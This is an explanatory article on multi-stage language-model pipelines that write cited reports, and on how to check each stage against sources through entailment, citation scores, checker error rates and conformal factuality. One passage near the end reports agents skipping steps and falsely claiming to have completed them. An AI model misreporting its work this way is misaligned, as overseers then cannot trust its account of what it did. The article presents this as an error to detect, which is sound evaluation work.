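# Language-model pipelines that write long cited reports, and how to check each stage against the sources

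## How a report-writing pipeline works and what "grounded" means

A report-writing pipeline is a program that answers a question with a long, cited report by making many calls to a language model. One call may turn the question into search terms, another may draft a section, and another may compare a finished sentence with the document it cites. When the output of one call becomes input to the next, the series is a *prompt chain*, and each step with its own task is a *stage*. The pipeline draws on a database of *source records*, which may be whole documents, passages or rows of a table. Anything a model writes on the way to the report, such as notes or an outline, is an *intermediate output*.

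A reader can ask three things about any sentence in such a report: whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the sentence is true. A sentence can cite a real source that does not support it, or match its source exactly and still be false because the source is wrong.

### Why one call struggles with a long report

One reason to use a pipeline is that the sources for a report often do not fit into a single prompt. A model reads text in *tokens*, pieces of about three quarters of a word, and its *context window* is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSynth-Eval*, built 96 report-writing tasks from published survey papers. For many of the tasks, the works the survey cites total more than a million words, or more than 1.3 million tokens. Most mainstream models at the time had windows below 256,000 tokens, and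 a few reached a million.

A model may use sources poorly even when they fit in its context window. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Compared with scores on inputs up to 128,000 tokens, overall scores that included the longer inputs were 24.3% lower on average, and 8.5% lower for the steadiest model, Claude Opus 4.6. Retrieval and question answering, which a report depends on, declined most. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, while it still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in the prompt. Newer models may do better, but performance starts to decline well before a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most of those models also became more likely to make up answers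 about things the documents never mention.

Length itself may not be the culprit. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one statement, that the secret code of the river is 4821, in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and varied only the text around it. Among random words and numbers, a small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered the code at least 96% of the time. Among statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, it managed 11 to 21%. The likely mechanism lies in how a model shares out its attention. The share that goes to the evidence is

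a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s is the evidence's match score and the sⱼ are the scores of all the other tokens. Irrelevant text scores low and adds almost nothing to the sum, whereas near-copies of the evidence add a great deal. Liu worked with one artificial retrieval task and models of at most three billion parameters, and did not manipulate attention directly, so the mechanism is a good predictor rather than a proven cause. But a research database often holds the same quantity for several years, regions and editions, and that looks much more like the rival codes than like random words. If so, the choice of what goes into each call matters more than how short the call is.

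Models have also had trouble producing long outputs. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models five times for 100-section documents. GPT-4o mini averaged seven sections and 959 words, less than 5% of the requested length. That model dates from 2024, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Even if a model could read every source and write a report of any length in a single call, its errors would be hard to trace. Suppose a forty-page report has a wrong figure on page twelve. The model may have missed the right figure, misread it, or read it correctly and then written something else. Each fault needs a different fix, but a single call leaves no intermediate output to show which one occurred.

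### Prompt chains and deep research systems

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) introduced prompt chaining, which breaks a complex task into smaller steps that an independent run of a model can each complete, with the output of one or more steps serving as input for the next. The paper's running example is blunt feedback on a talk: the slides have too many words, the presenter meanders, and the presenter doesn't engage the audience. When asked in a single prompt to make the feedback friendlier and add suggestions for every problem, the model wrote an impersonal paragraph that met only some of the requirements. With chaining, the same model split the feedback into separate problems, generated suggestions for each, and then composed a better paragraph from the results.

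Chaining has an older root in crowdsourcing, where employers split big jobs into small tasks for many online workers. Find-Fix-Verify, a crowdsourcing method for editing text, is a forerunner of the loops in today's pipelines that draft, check and revise. Chaining also inherited crowdsourcing's main weakness, that an early mistake carries through to later stages. In a study with 20 people, Wu and colleagues found that participants got better results with chains about 82% of the time. Participants could edit the intermediate outputs as they went, so the figure measures people and chains together. Their way of finding faults is more useful here. When a result looked wrong, they ran one step by itself, as a programmer tests one function, to see whether the fault was there.

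Zhang and colleagues tested whether a chain of model calls helps with long reports when no person intervenes, comparing two ways of writing their 96 surveys. In one, a single call received a short summary of every source and wrote the whole report. In the other, the model planned the report, chose papers for each section, read them in full, took notes, wrote the section and finally polished the whole report. The researchers scored both versions against checklists of about 200 points per task. With the staged method, GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 28.3 to 33.3, and its precision, which penalises points it got wrong, rose from 85.5 to 95.3. Its score for following instructions about structure, such as including a required table or classification, fell from 36.1 to 26.2. This was partly because GPT-5.2 often referred back to its earlier draft during polishing instead of reproducing the text.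 Excluding the tasks where this happened left 59, and the structure score on those was still only 28.4. The other three models showed no such drop. Some of the gain may come from better reading material rather than staging, because the staged version read full papers while the single call saw only summaries.

In its developers' guide *Building effective agents*, Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which models direct their own process. A *deep research system*, which OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer, is an agent whose models choose their own searches and then write a long cited report. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system as a model that, at each step, searches, fetches a page or stops. Everything it fetches goes into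 a pool of evidence D, and it generates the report from the original question q and that pool, r = f(q, D). In larger systems, an *orchestrator*, a model that directs other models, assigns the searches and assembles the final report.

A fixed chain can still contain branches and loops. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) counts a rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" as static, because its designer wrote the branch beforehand. A system that adds a new checker after seeing a bad draft is dynamic. *Deep Research Agents* (2025) argues that fixed pipelines generalise poorly because each distinct task needs its own, while Anthropic warns of higher costs and compounding errors when models steer themselves. Programs that write literature surveys have mostly kept to what *SurveyWeave* (2026) describes as a largely fixed sequence of retrieving, outlining and writing. Someone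 checking a fixed chain knows in advance which intermediate outputs will exist, but needs a complete log to see which path the models took in a deep research system.

### The stages

Pipelines differ in detail, but most of them contain some version of the following eight stages.

| Stage | Input | Output | What an inspector can look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The user's question | Sub-questions and search terms | Whether they cover the question and keep its dates and places |
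| Retrieval | Search terms, database | A ranked list of source records | Whether records known to matter are on the list |
| Notes | Retrieved records | Extracts or summaries, with record numbers | Each note beside its record |
| Outline | Question, notes | Headings, with records allotted to each | Sub-questions without a heading, headings without records |
| Section drafts | Heading, notes, earlier sections | Prose with citations | Each sentence beside the records it cites |
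| Check | Draft, cited records | A verdict on each claim | A sample of verdicts beside a person's own |
| Revision | Draft, verdicts | A corrected draft | Changes to flagged claims, and any new claims |
| Assembly | Revised sections | The finished report | Lost text, broken citation numbers, contradictions between sections |

*DeepWriter* (Mao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes, from end to end, a pipeline that writes reports from a fixed collection of PDF files. At the query stage, a model rewrites the user's question to remove ambiguity, then splits it into requests for facts, figures and the viewpoints of other authors. For example, if the user asks for the world's total trade volume in 2024, the model first has to settle which countries to count. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because a report can cite its sources correctly and still answer a slightly different question.

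For retrieval, the program turns each sub-question and each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the records whose numbers are closest to the sub-question's. The database stores documents, pages and small chunks separately, with page numbers and positions, so a citation can lead to a paragraph instead of a 300-page file. It also stores tables and charts, and a vision model writes a caption for each to make them easier to find, so the database contains model-written text before the user asks anything.

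A pipeline can take notes before or after it writes the outline. Mao and colleagues generate section titles first and then sort the retrieved records under them. The staged workflow in *DeepSynth-Eval* summarises every source, plans the report from the summaries, and then takes more detailed notes for each section. STORM, an early system that Shao, Jiang and colleagues describe in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024), retrieves sources again for each section because the whole collection will not fit in one context window.

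DeepWriter drafts each section from the title, the records for that section and a summary of the text so far. The summary saves room in the prompt and discourages repetition, but it omits the exact wording of earlier sections. The same quantity can therefore appear with different values in two sections, and a check that takes one sentence at a time will miss the inconsistency.

Some checks take only a few lines of code, such as confirming that every cited record number exists in the database or that a quotation occurs word for word in its source. Deciding whether a passage supports a paraphrase requires a *checker*, a model or program that judges whether given source text entails a claim. A checker that is a general language model working from a prompt is called an *LLM judge*. Checks can also come before the draft; Anthropic gives the example of testing an outline against set criteria. Once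 the draft has been checked, a model revises the flagged sentences, and its corrections need their own check because they are new text.

A whole report can go missing during assembly, as happens when GPT-5.2 points to a previous draft instead of including the text. DeepWriter also looks for sources at this stage. In the algorithm that Mao and colleagues publish, the program goes through the finished prose and searches for a source for each claim. Because the claim is written before its source is found, this design risks accepting the nearest match even if it doesn't support the claim.

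### Steps that copy and steps that write

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) distinguishes between generative and non-generative steps. A non-generative step outputs only unmodified spans of its input, while a generative step may alter the text or add to it. Retrieval is normally non-generative, and drafting and revision are generative. If a pipeline has only one generative step, comparing the report with the sources reveals an error and shows which step introduced it. If there are several, the comparison still reveals the error but doesn't show where it arose. There can then be many places to look, since one process that Metropolitansky and Larson studied produced more than 100,000 intermediate outputs.

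At the notes stage, the designer can have the model write summaries, which are new text, or extract snippets, which are spans copied from the passage. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. On one of their datasets, both kinds of note were about a sixth as long as the original passages on average, so more of them fit into a prompt. A program can check a snippet by searching for it in the original, which is useful because the model that Gao and colleagues asked for snippets could, in principle, have changed a word. Metropolitansky and Larson prevent this by having a program number every sentence. The model returns the numbers of the sentences it selects, together with a summary of what they say. The program discards any number that matches no sentence and fetches the original sentences for the rest, so the selected sentences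 cannot be invented, although the summary could still contain errors. Even an accurately copied sentence can be unclear on its own. For example, a reader of "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010" needs the sentence before it to know who "he" is and which company he ran.

This problem is worse with tables. The number 412 in a cell is meaningless without its row label, column heading, unit and date, and perhaps a footnote about who was left out of the count. A faithful copy of a table row must include all of these. Reports also need figures that no cell contains, such as totals, differences and percentages. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give an example in which a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a system writes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition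 is correct, but to accept the sentence a reader must also know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions. When a model does sums like this while drafting, the prose doesn't show the calculation. A separate program can do the arithmetic and record the calculation for an inspector to see.

### Claims, entailment and citation scores

A *claim* is a single statement that a reader can check on its own, and one sentence may hold several. Metropolitansky and Larson's example, "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare", contains one claim about the acquisitions and another about their purpose. A claim must also make sense out of context, so "He was 25 years old" needs to specify who he was and when.

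A source *entails* a claim if a careful reader of the source would conclude that the claim holds. The idea comes from a series of research competitions on language understanding. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats the standard definition that a text entails a hypothesis if, typically, a human reading the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof, and a text can entail a hypothesis without the hypothesis entailing the text. "Most likely" leaves room for dispute, so later researchers have tightened the definition. Rashkin and colleagues ask whether a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson require the source to strongly imply the entire claim, without assumptions or outside knowledge. The film example probably passes the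 first of these tests but may well fail Metropolitansky and Larson's.

A claim is *grounded* if the source records entail it. If they do not, it is an *unsupported claim*, which many writers call a hallucination. The records may contradict an unsupported claim, give only weak evidence for it, or not address it. Whether a claim is grounded does not determine whether it is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment.

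Two scores summarise how well a text uses its citations, and Gao and colleagues supply the usual formulas. Let s be a sentence, C the set of records it cites, and φ(C, s) a checker that returns 1 if the records in C, joined together, entail s, and 0 otherwise. Then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0.

*Citation recall* is the average of recall(s) over the sentences that need a citation. Gao and colleagues average over all sentences because they observed that nearly every sentence in such answers needs one.

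For precision they first define an irrelevant citation. A record c in C is irrelevant if it does not entail the sentence alone and the others manage without it:

φ({c}, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0.

*Citation precision* is the average of precision(c) over all citations in the text. A redundant source doesn't lower the score if it entails the sentence by itself. The rule allows this because human authors often cite two sources where one would do.

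Gao and colleagues showed that a system could get almost perfect marks on both scores by returning the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. Such a response would leave out most of the answer.

### Three records about one hospital

An invented case shows how the definitions work. The database holds three records about a hospital:

- Record 1, a table row: nurses employed in 2024, 412.
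- Record 2, a table row: nurses employed in 2025, 371.
- Record 3, a line from a staff report: 38% of leavers named pay as a reason.

The pipeline writes "Nurse numbers fell 10% because of pay" and cites all three records, which exist. The sentence claims that nurse numbers fell 10% and that pay caused the fall. Records 1 and 2 together entail the first claim, since a fall from 412 to 371 is 9.95%, which rounds to 10%. A checker that only looks for matching numbers would reject this claim, because no record contains the figure 10%.

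Pay may have contributed to the fall, but the records do not establish that it explains it. Record 3 does not say whether the leavers were nurses or what year they left. Even if they were nurses who left between the two counts, a headcount also depends on how many people joined. Suppose 60 nurses left and 19 joined. About 23 of the leavers would have named pay, and if all of them had stayed, numbers would still have fallen by about 18. The sentence therefore has recall 0, and because precision requires recall, all three of its citations score 0 for precision, including the two that prove the fall. Splitting the sentence into claims before checking avoids this.

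A revision might keep only "Nurse numbers fell 10% between 2024 and 2025". The sentence is now grounded, but the pipeline can still cite it badly in several ways.

| Citation | Does the cited record exist? | Does it entail the sentence? | Does the database entail it? | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes, together | Yes | 1 |
| Record 3 (wrong citation) | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
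| None (missing citation) | No record cited | No record cited | Yes | 0 |
| "Record 4, workforce audit" (invented record) | No | No | Yes | 0 |

The three faulty versions get the same score, although a lookup immediately exposes the invented record, while finding the wrong citation takes a reader or a checker. Citing records 1 and 2 would fix all three, but no citation could have fixed the claim about pay.

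If the sentence cites all three records, recall is 1. Precision is two thirds because record 3 is irrelevant: it doesn't support any of the sentence on its own, and the other two records suffice without it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can also wrongly penalize citations that support part of a sentence. Suppose the pipeline cites records 1 and 2 along with a new record 5, an annual report that gives both headcounts. Record 5 suffices alone, and records 1 and 2 each supply only half of the comparison, so the formula marks both as irrelevant. Adding a good source has lowered precision to one third.

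Column headings can also show that the subtraction is invalid. If record 1 counts people and record 2 counts full-time equivalents, subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. A careful reader of the full table would notice this, but a checker given only the notes "412 nurses" and "371 nurses" will pass the sentence.

Finally, suppose the headings agree but a hospital clerk typed 371 instead of 391. The number of nurses really fell by 21, or 5%. The sentence is false, even though it cites two existing records that entail it and has a recall and precision of 1. Checking these three records wouldn't reveal the error, so someone has to find a second source for the number of nurses in 2025.

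## Theory: how errors accumulate and what a check can guarantee

### The pipeline as a graph

One run of a pipeline involves many pieces of text, such as source records, notes and drafted sections. Metropolitansky and Larson arrange them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. Each point, or *node*, is one piece of text. An arrow, or *edge*, from one text to another means that the first was part of the input to the step that wrote the second. Source records are the *roots* because no arrow leads into them, and the finished report is the final node. A pipeline that loops still fits because each revised draft counts as a new node.

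A claim in the report is grounded if the roots with a path to the report entail it. Comparing every claim with all of those records is a lot of work. It would often be less work to compare each text only with its direct inputs: the notes with the records, the draft with the notes, and the revision with the draft.

If entailment were strict, checking each stage against the one before it would be enough. A strictly entails B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. Suppose the records entail the notes and the notes entail the draft. In any situation in which the records are true, the notes are true, and so the draft is true as well. Logicians call this property *transitivity*. The same reasoning covers any number of steps, so a report that passed the check at every step would be grounded in the original records.

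Metropolitansky and Larson's standard of strong implication is looser, however, and it is not transitive. Suppose a record reads "The board approved a pay rise for nurses in March and withdrew it in April, before anyone received it". A model notes that the board approved a pay rise for nurses in March, which follows strictly from the record. The draft then says that nurses earned more from the spring. A careful reader who sees only the note might well accept this claim, so both steps can pass, but anyone who sees the record will reject the claim as ungrounded.

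Assigning probabilities to the steps doesn't make it enough to check them one at a time. If each of four steps makes its conclusion 95% likely, multiplying gives 81%, but this is valid only if the earlier texts contain nothing else that bears on the claim. Here they contain the withdrawn pay rise, which takes the probability close to zero. Checks on single steps are good for finding where an error arose, but to establish that a claim is grounded, someone has to compare it with the records.

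### How distortions add up

Suppose that a claim goes through four rewrites, as a note, a draft, a revision and a final polish, and that each rewrite preserves its meaning with probability 0.98. The chance that it survives all four is

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92.

In a report with 400 claims, about 369 survive and 31 are distorted. The number distorted falls to 16 if the survival rate per rewrite is 0.99 and rises to 74 if it is 0.95.

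This calculation assumes that every claim has the same chance of surviving each step, whatever happened before, and that no later step repairs an earlier distortion. Real chains break both assumptions. Some claims are harder to paraphrase than others. If a tenth of the claims survive each rewrite with probability 0.8 and the rest always survive, the average for the first rewrite is still 0.98, but four rewrites distort only about 24 claims, because the fragile ones mostly fail early. If every claim instead survives with probability 0.98 and each rewrite also restores half of the distorted claims it receives, about 15 are wrong at the end, and further rewrites hardly change that. But a model can restore only what is in its input, so a revision step that reads the notes and not the records will not correct a misread record.

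Errors can also come in clusters, as when ten sentences rely on one bad note. Clustering doesn't change the average of 31, but some reports will have hardly any distorted claims and others a great many. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, annotated 225 runs of agents on industrial maintenance tasks and sorted the errors into five types. Human reviewers found errors in 68% of the runs, and 48.7% of the faulty runs contained more than one type. This is weak evidence against independence, because with errors this common, independent errors of five equally frequent types would already produce a figure of about 40%.

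### What a checker's flags are worth

Suppose 40 of the 400 claims are unsupported and a checker goes through all 400. It catches some share of the unsupported claims and passes some share of the supported ones. The table uses two pairs of these shares, which Metropolitansky and Larson measured for VeriTrail, their detection method, running on GPT-4o at two settings.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
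|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 70.8% | 86.5% |
| Supported claims passed | 96.4% | 82.8% |
| Unsupported claims missed, of 40 | 12 | 5 |
| False alarms, of 360 | 13 | 62 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 36% |
| Unsupported share of the claims that pass | 3.3% | 1.8% |

The strict setting catches about six more unsupported claims but raises 49 more false alarms, or roughly eight for each extra catch. It is worth using if a person reviews the flags, but not if a program deletes every flagged sentence.

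The share of flags that are right also depends on how many claims are unsupported in the first place. Let u be that share, t the share of unsupported claims the checker catches, and f the share of supported claims it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = u·t / (u·t + (1 − u)·f).

If better drafting cuts the unsupported claims from 40 to 8, only 29% of the same checker's flags are correct at the lenient setting and 9% at the strict one. A checker that was useful on a poor draft can therefore produce mostly false alarms once the drafting improves.

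Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which few readers of a report would do. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that when a tenth of the statements are wrong, a verifier has to exceed 90% accuracy to do better than passing everything. The lenient setting is right about 94% of the time and the strict one 83%. Judged by accuracy, the strict setting is therefore worse than no check at all, even though it finds 35 of the 40 unsupported claims.

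### When checkers share errors

A second checker could catch some of the 12 unsupported claims that the first one missed. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first one's, only about 3 unsupported claims would get past both, but false alarms would rise from 13 to about 25.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) gives the result for checkers with a common blind spot. Let a be the share of claims that are invalid and c the share of those that no checker in the family can detect. Let d be the probability that at least one checker flags any other invalid claim, and r the probability that a flag leads to a repair. The share of claims that remain invalid is

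a·c + a·(1 − c)·(1 − d·r).

Adding checkers moves d towards 1 but does not change a·c. Suppose that 6 of the 12 missed claims lie in the blind spot. Two checkers together then miss about 7 claims and ten miss 6, so checkers after the second or third catch few additional errors. If their false alarms are independent, the ten checkers together also flag about 110 supported claims.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Shared errors make checking less reliable because a judge that would have made the same mistake will mark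 it as correct.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges directly, on the task of choosing the better of two responses. They summarise a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation ρ, by the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ).

The main panel consisted of five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between these ten judges was 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Adding five small models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 independent judges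 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three strong judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%). More diverse judges are therefore of limited help if the added ones are weak. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and decision models, which are a different kind of judge.

The extreme case is a writer that checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to medical image questions from six small open models and had each model judge all of them, without saying which model had written which. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than the others' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. A model that accepts half of other models'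 errors would therefore accept 70 to 90% of its own. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem afresh didn't help much, because it reached the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. When the verdicts were used as feedback over five rounds, only 1.5 to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers ended up corrected, far below the one in two per rewrite assumed above.

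These odds probably overstate the problem for citation checks, because comparing a sentence with a paragraph is easier than reading an X-ray twice. But *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a stronger model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro checked solutions to hard mathematics problems, it was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions.

There are still reasons to have a model check its own drafts. *VeriHarness* (2026) observes that a checker can focus on a single claim, compare drafts that disagree, and look up evidence that the writer never opened. Jin and colleagues also got better results from the same models by having them name a specific visual difference between the proposed answer and a rival answer, then look for it without knowing which answer was which.

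The text a checker reads can matter as much as the model that does the checking. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) changed one figure in the evidence that a financial question-answering system used. Accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but repeated answers agreed with one another about as often as before. A check against the altered evidence caught 35% of the errors, while a check against the original passage caught 77%. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model, the figures were 68% and 90%. Local checks have the same weakness, because a checker that reads the writer's notes instead of the source can miss errors in the notes.

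### Conformal factuality

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduces conformal factuality, a method that gets a statistical guarantee from imperfect scores by deleting doubtful claims until the rest are probably all correct.

1. Split an answer into claims and give each one a confidence score. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 answered the same question five more times, and the score was the number of those answers that contained the claim.
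2. Do this for n example questions and have people label every claim as supported or unsupported. These examples are the *calibration set*.
3. For each example, find the lowest cut-off that is safe, meaning that only supported claims score at or above it, or above any higher cut-off. It lies just above the highest-scoring unsupported claim.
4. Sort the n cut-offs and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where α is the failure rate the user will tolerate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below it.

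With 50 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the method picks the 46th cut-off. The guarantee is that

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is supported) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit requires that no two cut-offs are equal.

A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same population as the examples, its cut-off is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands at or below the chosen position is therefore at least 1 − α, and in that case the chosen cut-off is safe for the new answer too. The assumption about the population is called *exchangeability*, which means that the examples and the new case could swap places without changing any probabilities. The proof doesn't require the scores to be accurate. Random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, but they would delete much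 more.

The scores determine how much text is left. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests on biographies, deleting around half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. The researchers note that the cut-off can be so high that it removes every claim, and an empty answer counts as correct.

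The guarantee also depends on the labelled examples, so it applies only to the labellers' interpretation of "supported" and is affected by their mistakes. The probability is an average over questions, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, so a pipeline could meet a 90% target overall and miss it badly on one topic.

The guarantee is also harder to get for long reports. It applies to whole answers, so the examples must be whole reports. A 95% target needs at least 19 of them, which means 7,600 labels if each report has 400 claims. A report with 40 unsupported claims also has 40 chances for one of them to score high and raise the cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto describe a variant that guarantees only that a chosen fraction of the remaining claims are supported. It helped little on the short answers they tested, but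 it could help more on a report.

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) extended the method to claims that depend on each other. Deleting claims one at a time can remove step 2 of an argument and keep step 3, which refers to it. The researchers had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims rely on which, and then kept a claim only if they also kept every claim it relied on. On mathematics problems they reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard and kept at least 80% of the claims. Reports need something similar, since "this fall was steepest in surgery" makes no sense if the sentence about the fall has been deleted.

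Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, deliberately broke exchangeability. When they set the cut-off using GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target but left many more answers empty. Changing a pipeline's writing model will therefore probably require labelling new examples. Small models trained to judge entailment produced scores as good as those of large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

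Systems that search in several steps lose the most claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set a 95% target on three sets of questions and kept 4 to 31% of the claims. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), they let GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B choose their own searches and kept 11 to 43%. On one set of questions, 83% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were empty, about 15% were fully supported and 2% contained an unsupported claim. This comfortably meets the target because empty answers contain no unsupported claims, but only 89% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

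Some of this loss may be avoidable. With 30 calibration examples, a 95% target selects the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so one answer with a high-scoring mistake can set the cut-off for all the others. The scores also measured how similar a claim was in meaning to the retrieved passages, and "nurse numbers rose" may score about the same as "nurse numbers fell" against a passage on nurse numbers. Scoring whether the passages support the claim (entailment) might keep more claims. The labels may also be unreliable, because the model family that wrote the answers also decided which claims were supported, so errors it tends to miss when writing are likely to be missed in the labels too.

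### What entailment checks cannot cover

Even a checker that could determine exactly what the records entail would pass some bad reports. It takes the roots of the graph as given, so it cannot catch errors in the records, such as the hospital clerk's typing mistake. A second record that agrees with the first adds evidence only if neither was copied from the other, for the same reason that judges with correlated errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges.

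Entailment checks also miss omissions. If the records entail a set of claims, they entail every subset, so deleting claims can't make a grounded report ungrounded. Checks that go beyond entailment struggle with omissions too. In an experiment with flawed chains of reasoning, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing premises were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect. Finding an omission, unlike finding a contradiction, requires knowing what the text should have included.

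One-sided selection omits evidence that points in one direction. Suppose nurse numbers fell in three wards and rose in five, and the report describes only the three. Every sentence is grounded, and citation recall and precision are perfect, but the reader comes away believing that the hospital is losing nurses. Catching this requires going through each record and checking whether the report takes account of it. Even that check covers only the records in the graph. If the search never retrieved the records for the five wards where numbers rose, they aren't nodes, and nothing in the run indicates that they exist.

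Finally, some sentences are about the research itself, such as "no later headcount is available" or "all the annual reports were reviewed". No source record can entail these, because they describe what the pipeline did. Badave and colleagues treat skipped steps and false claims to have completed a step as a separate type of error, which made up 38.5% of the failures they identified. Detecting these errors requires a log of the run and a description of the steps the pipeline was supposed to carry out.

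## Experiments on research and outlining

Checking a finished draft can't recover a record that the search missed, so a report depends heavily on what the pipeline does before it starts writing. Shao and colleagues designed STORM around this pre-writing stage in 2024. They ran it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. Its design still matters because researchers building later planners copied parts of it and compared their results against it.

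### How STORM works

STORM starts from a topic and ends with an article in the style of Wikipedia.

1. A model lists related topics, and the program fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. From these the model derives five *perspectives*, which are descriptions of editors with different interests. A sixth covers the basic facts. On the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, for example, an event planner might ask about transport and budget, which a general reader would probably not think of.
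2. For each perspective, the model plays both sides of a conversation of up to five rounds. As the writer, it asks one question at a time. As the expert, it turns the question into search queries and answers from the results, after a filter has removed sources that Wikipedia's guidelines treat as untrustworthy. The writer sees the earlier answers and can follow them up.
3. The model drafts an outline from the topic alone, using what it learned in training.
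4. It then refines the outline using the conversations.
5. For each section, the program retrieves the collected sources closest in meaning to the headings. The model writes all the sections in parallel, with citations.
6. The program joins the sections, and the model deletes repetition and adds a summary at the top.

### Heading soft recall

Shao and colleagues tested the outlines by comparing them with the headings of human-written articles. Their test set, FreshWiki, consists of good-quality Wikipedia pages that were among the most edited between February 2022 and September 2023. These pages were recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. They used 100 articles of up to 3,000 words each.

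An exact comparison would give no credit for "Aftermath" when the human article has "Consequences". *Heading soft recall* therefore uses the similarity in meaning between two headings, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Each heading in a set A counts for less if the set contains others like it:

count(Aᵢ) = 1 / Σⱼ sim(Aᵢ, Aⱼ)

The sum includes the heading itself, so a unique heading counts as 1 and two identical ones count as a half each. The size of a set is the sum of its counts. If G is the set of human headings and P the set in the generated outline, then

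soft recall = (size(G) + size(P) − size(G and P pooled)) / size(G).

Suppose the human article has the headings "Background" and "Damage", the outline has "Damage" and "Rescue", and different headings have a similarity of 0. Each set of headings has size 2. The pooled set has size 3, because the two copies of "Damage" count as one. The soft recall is (2 + 2 − 3) / 2, or 50%.

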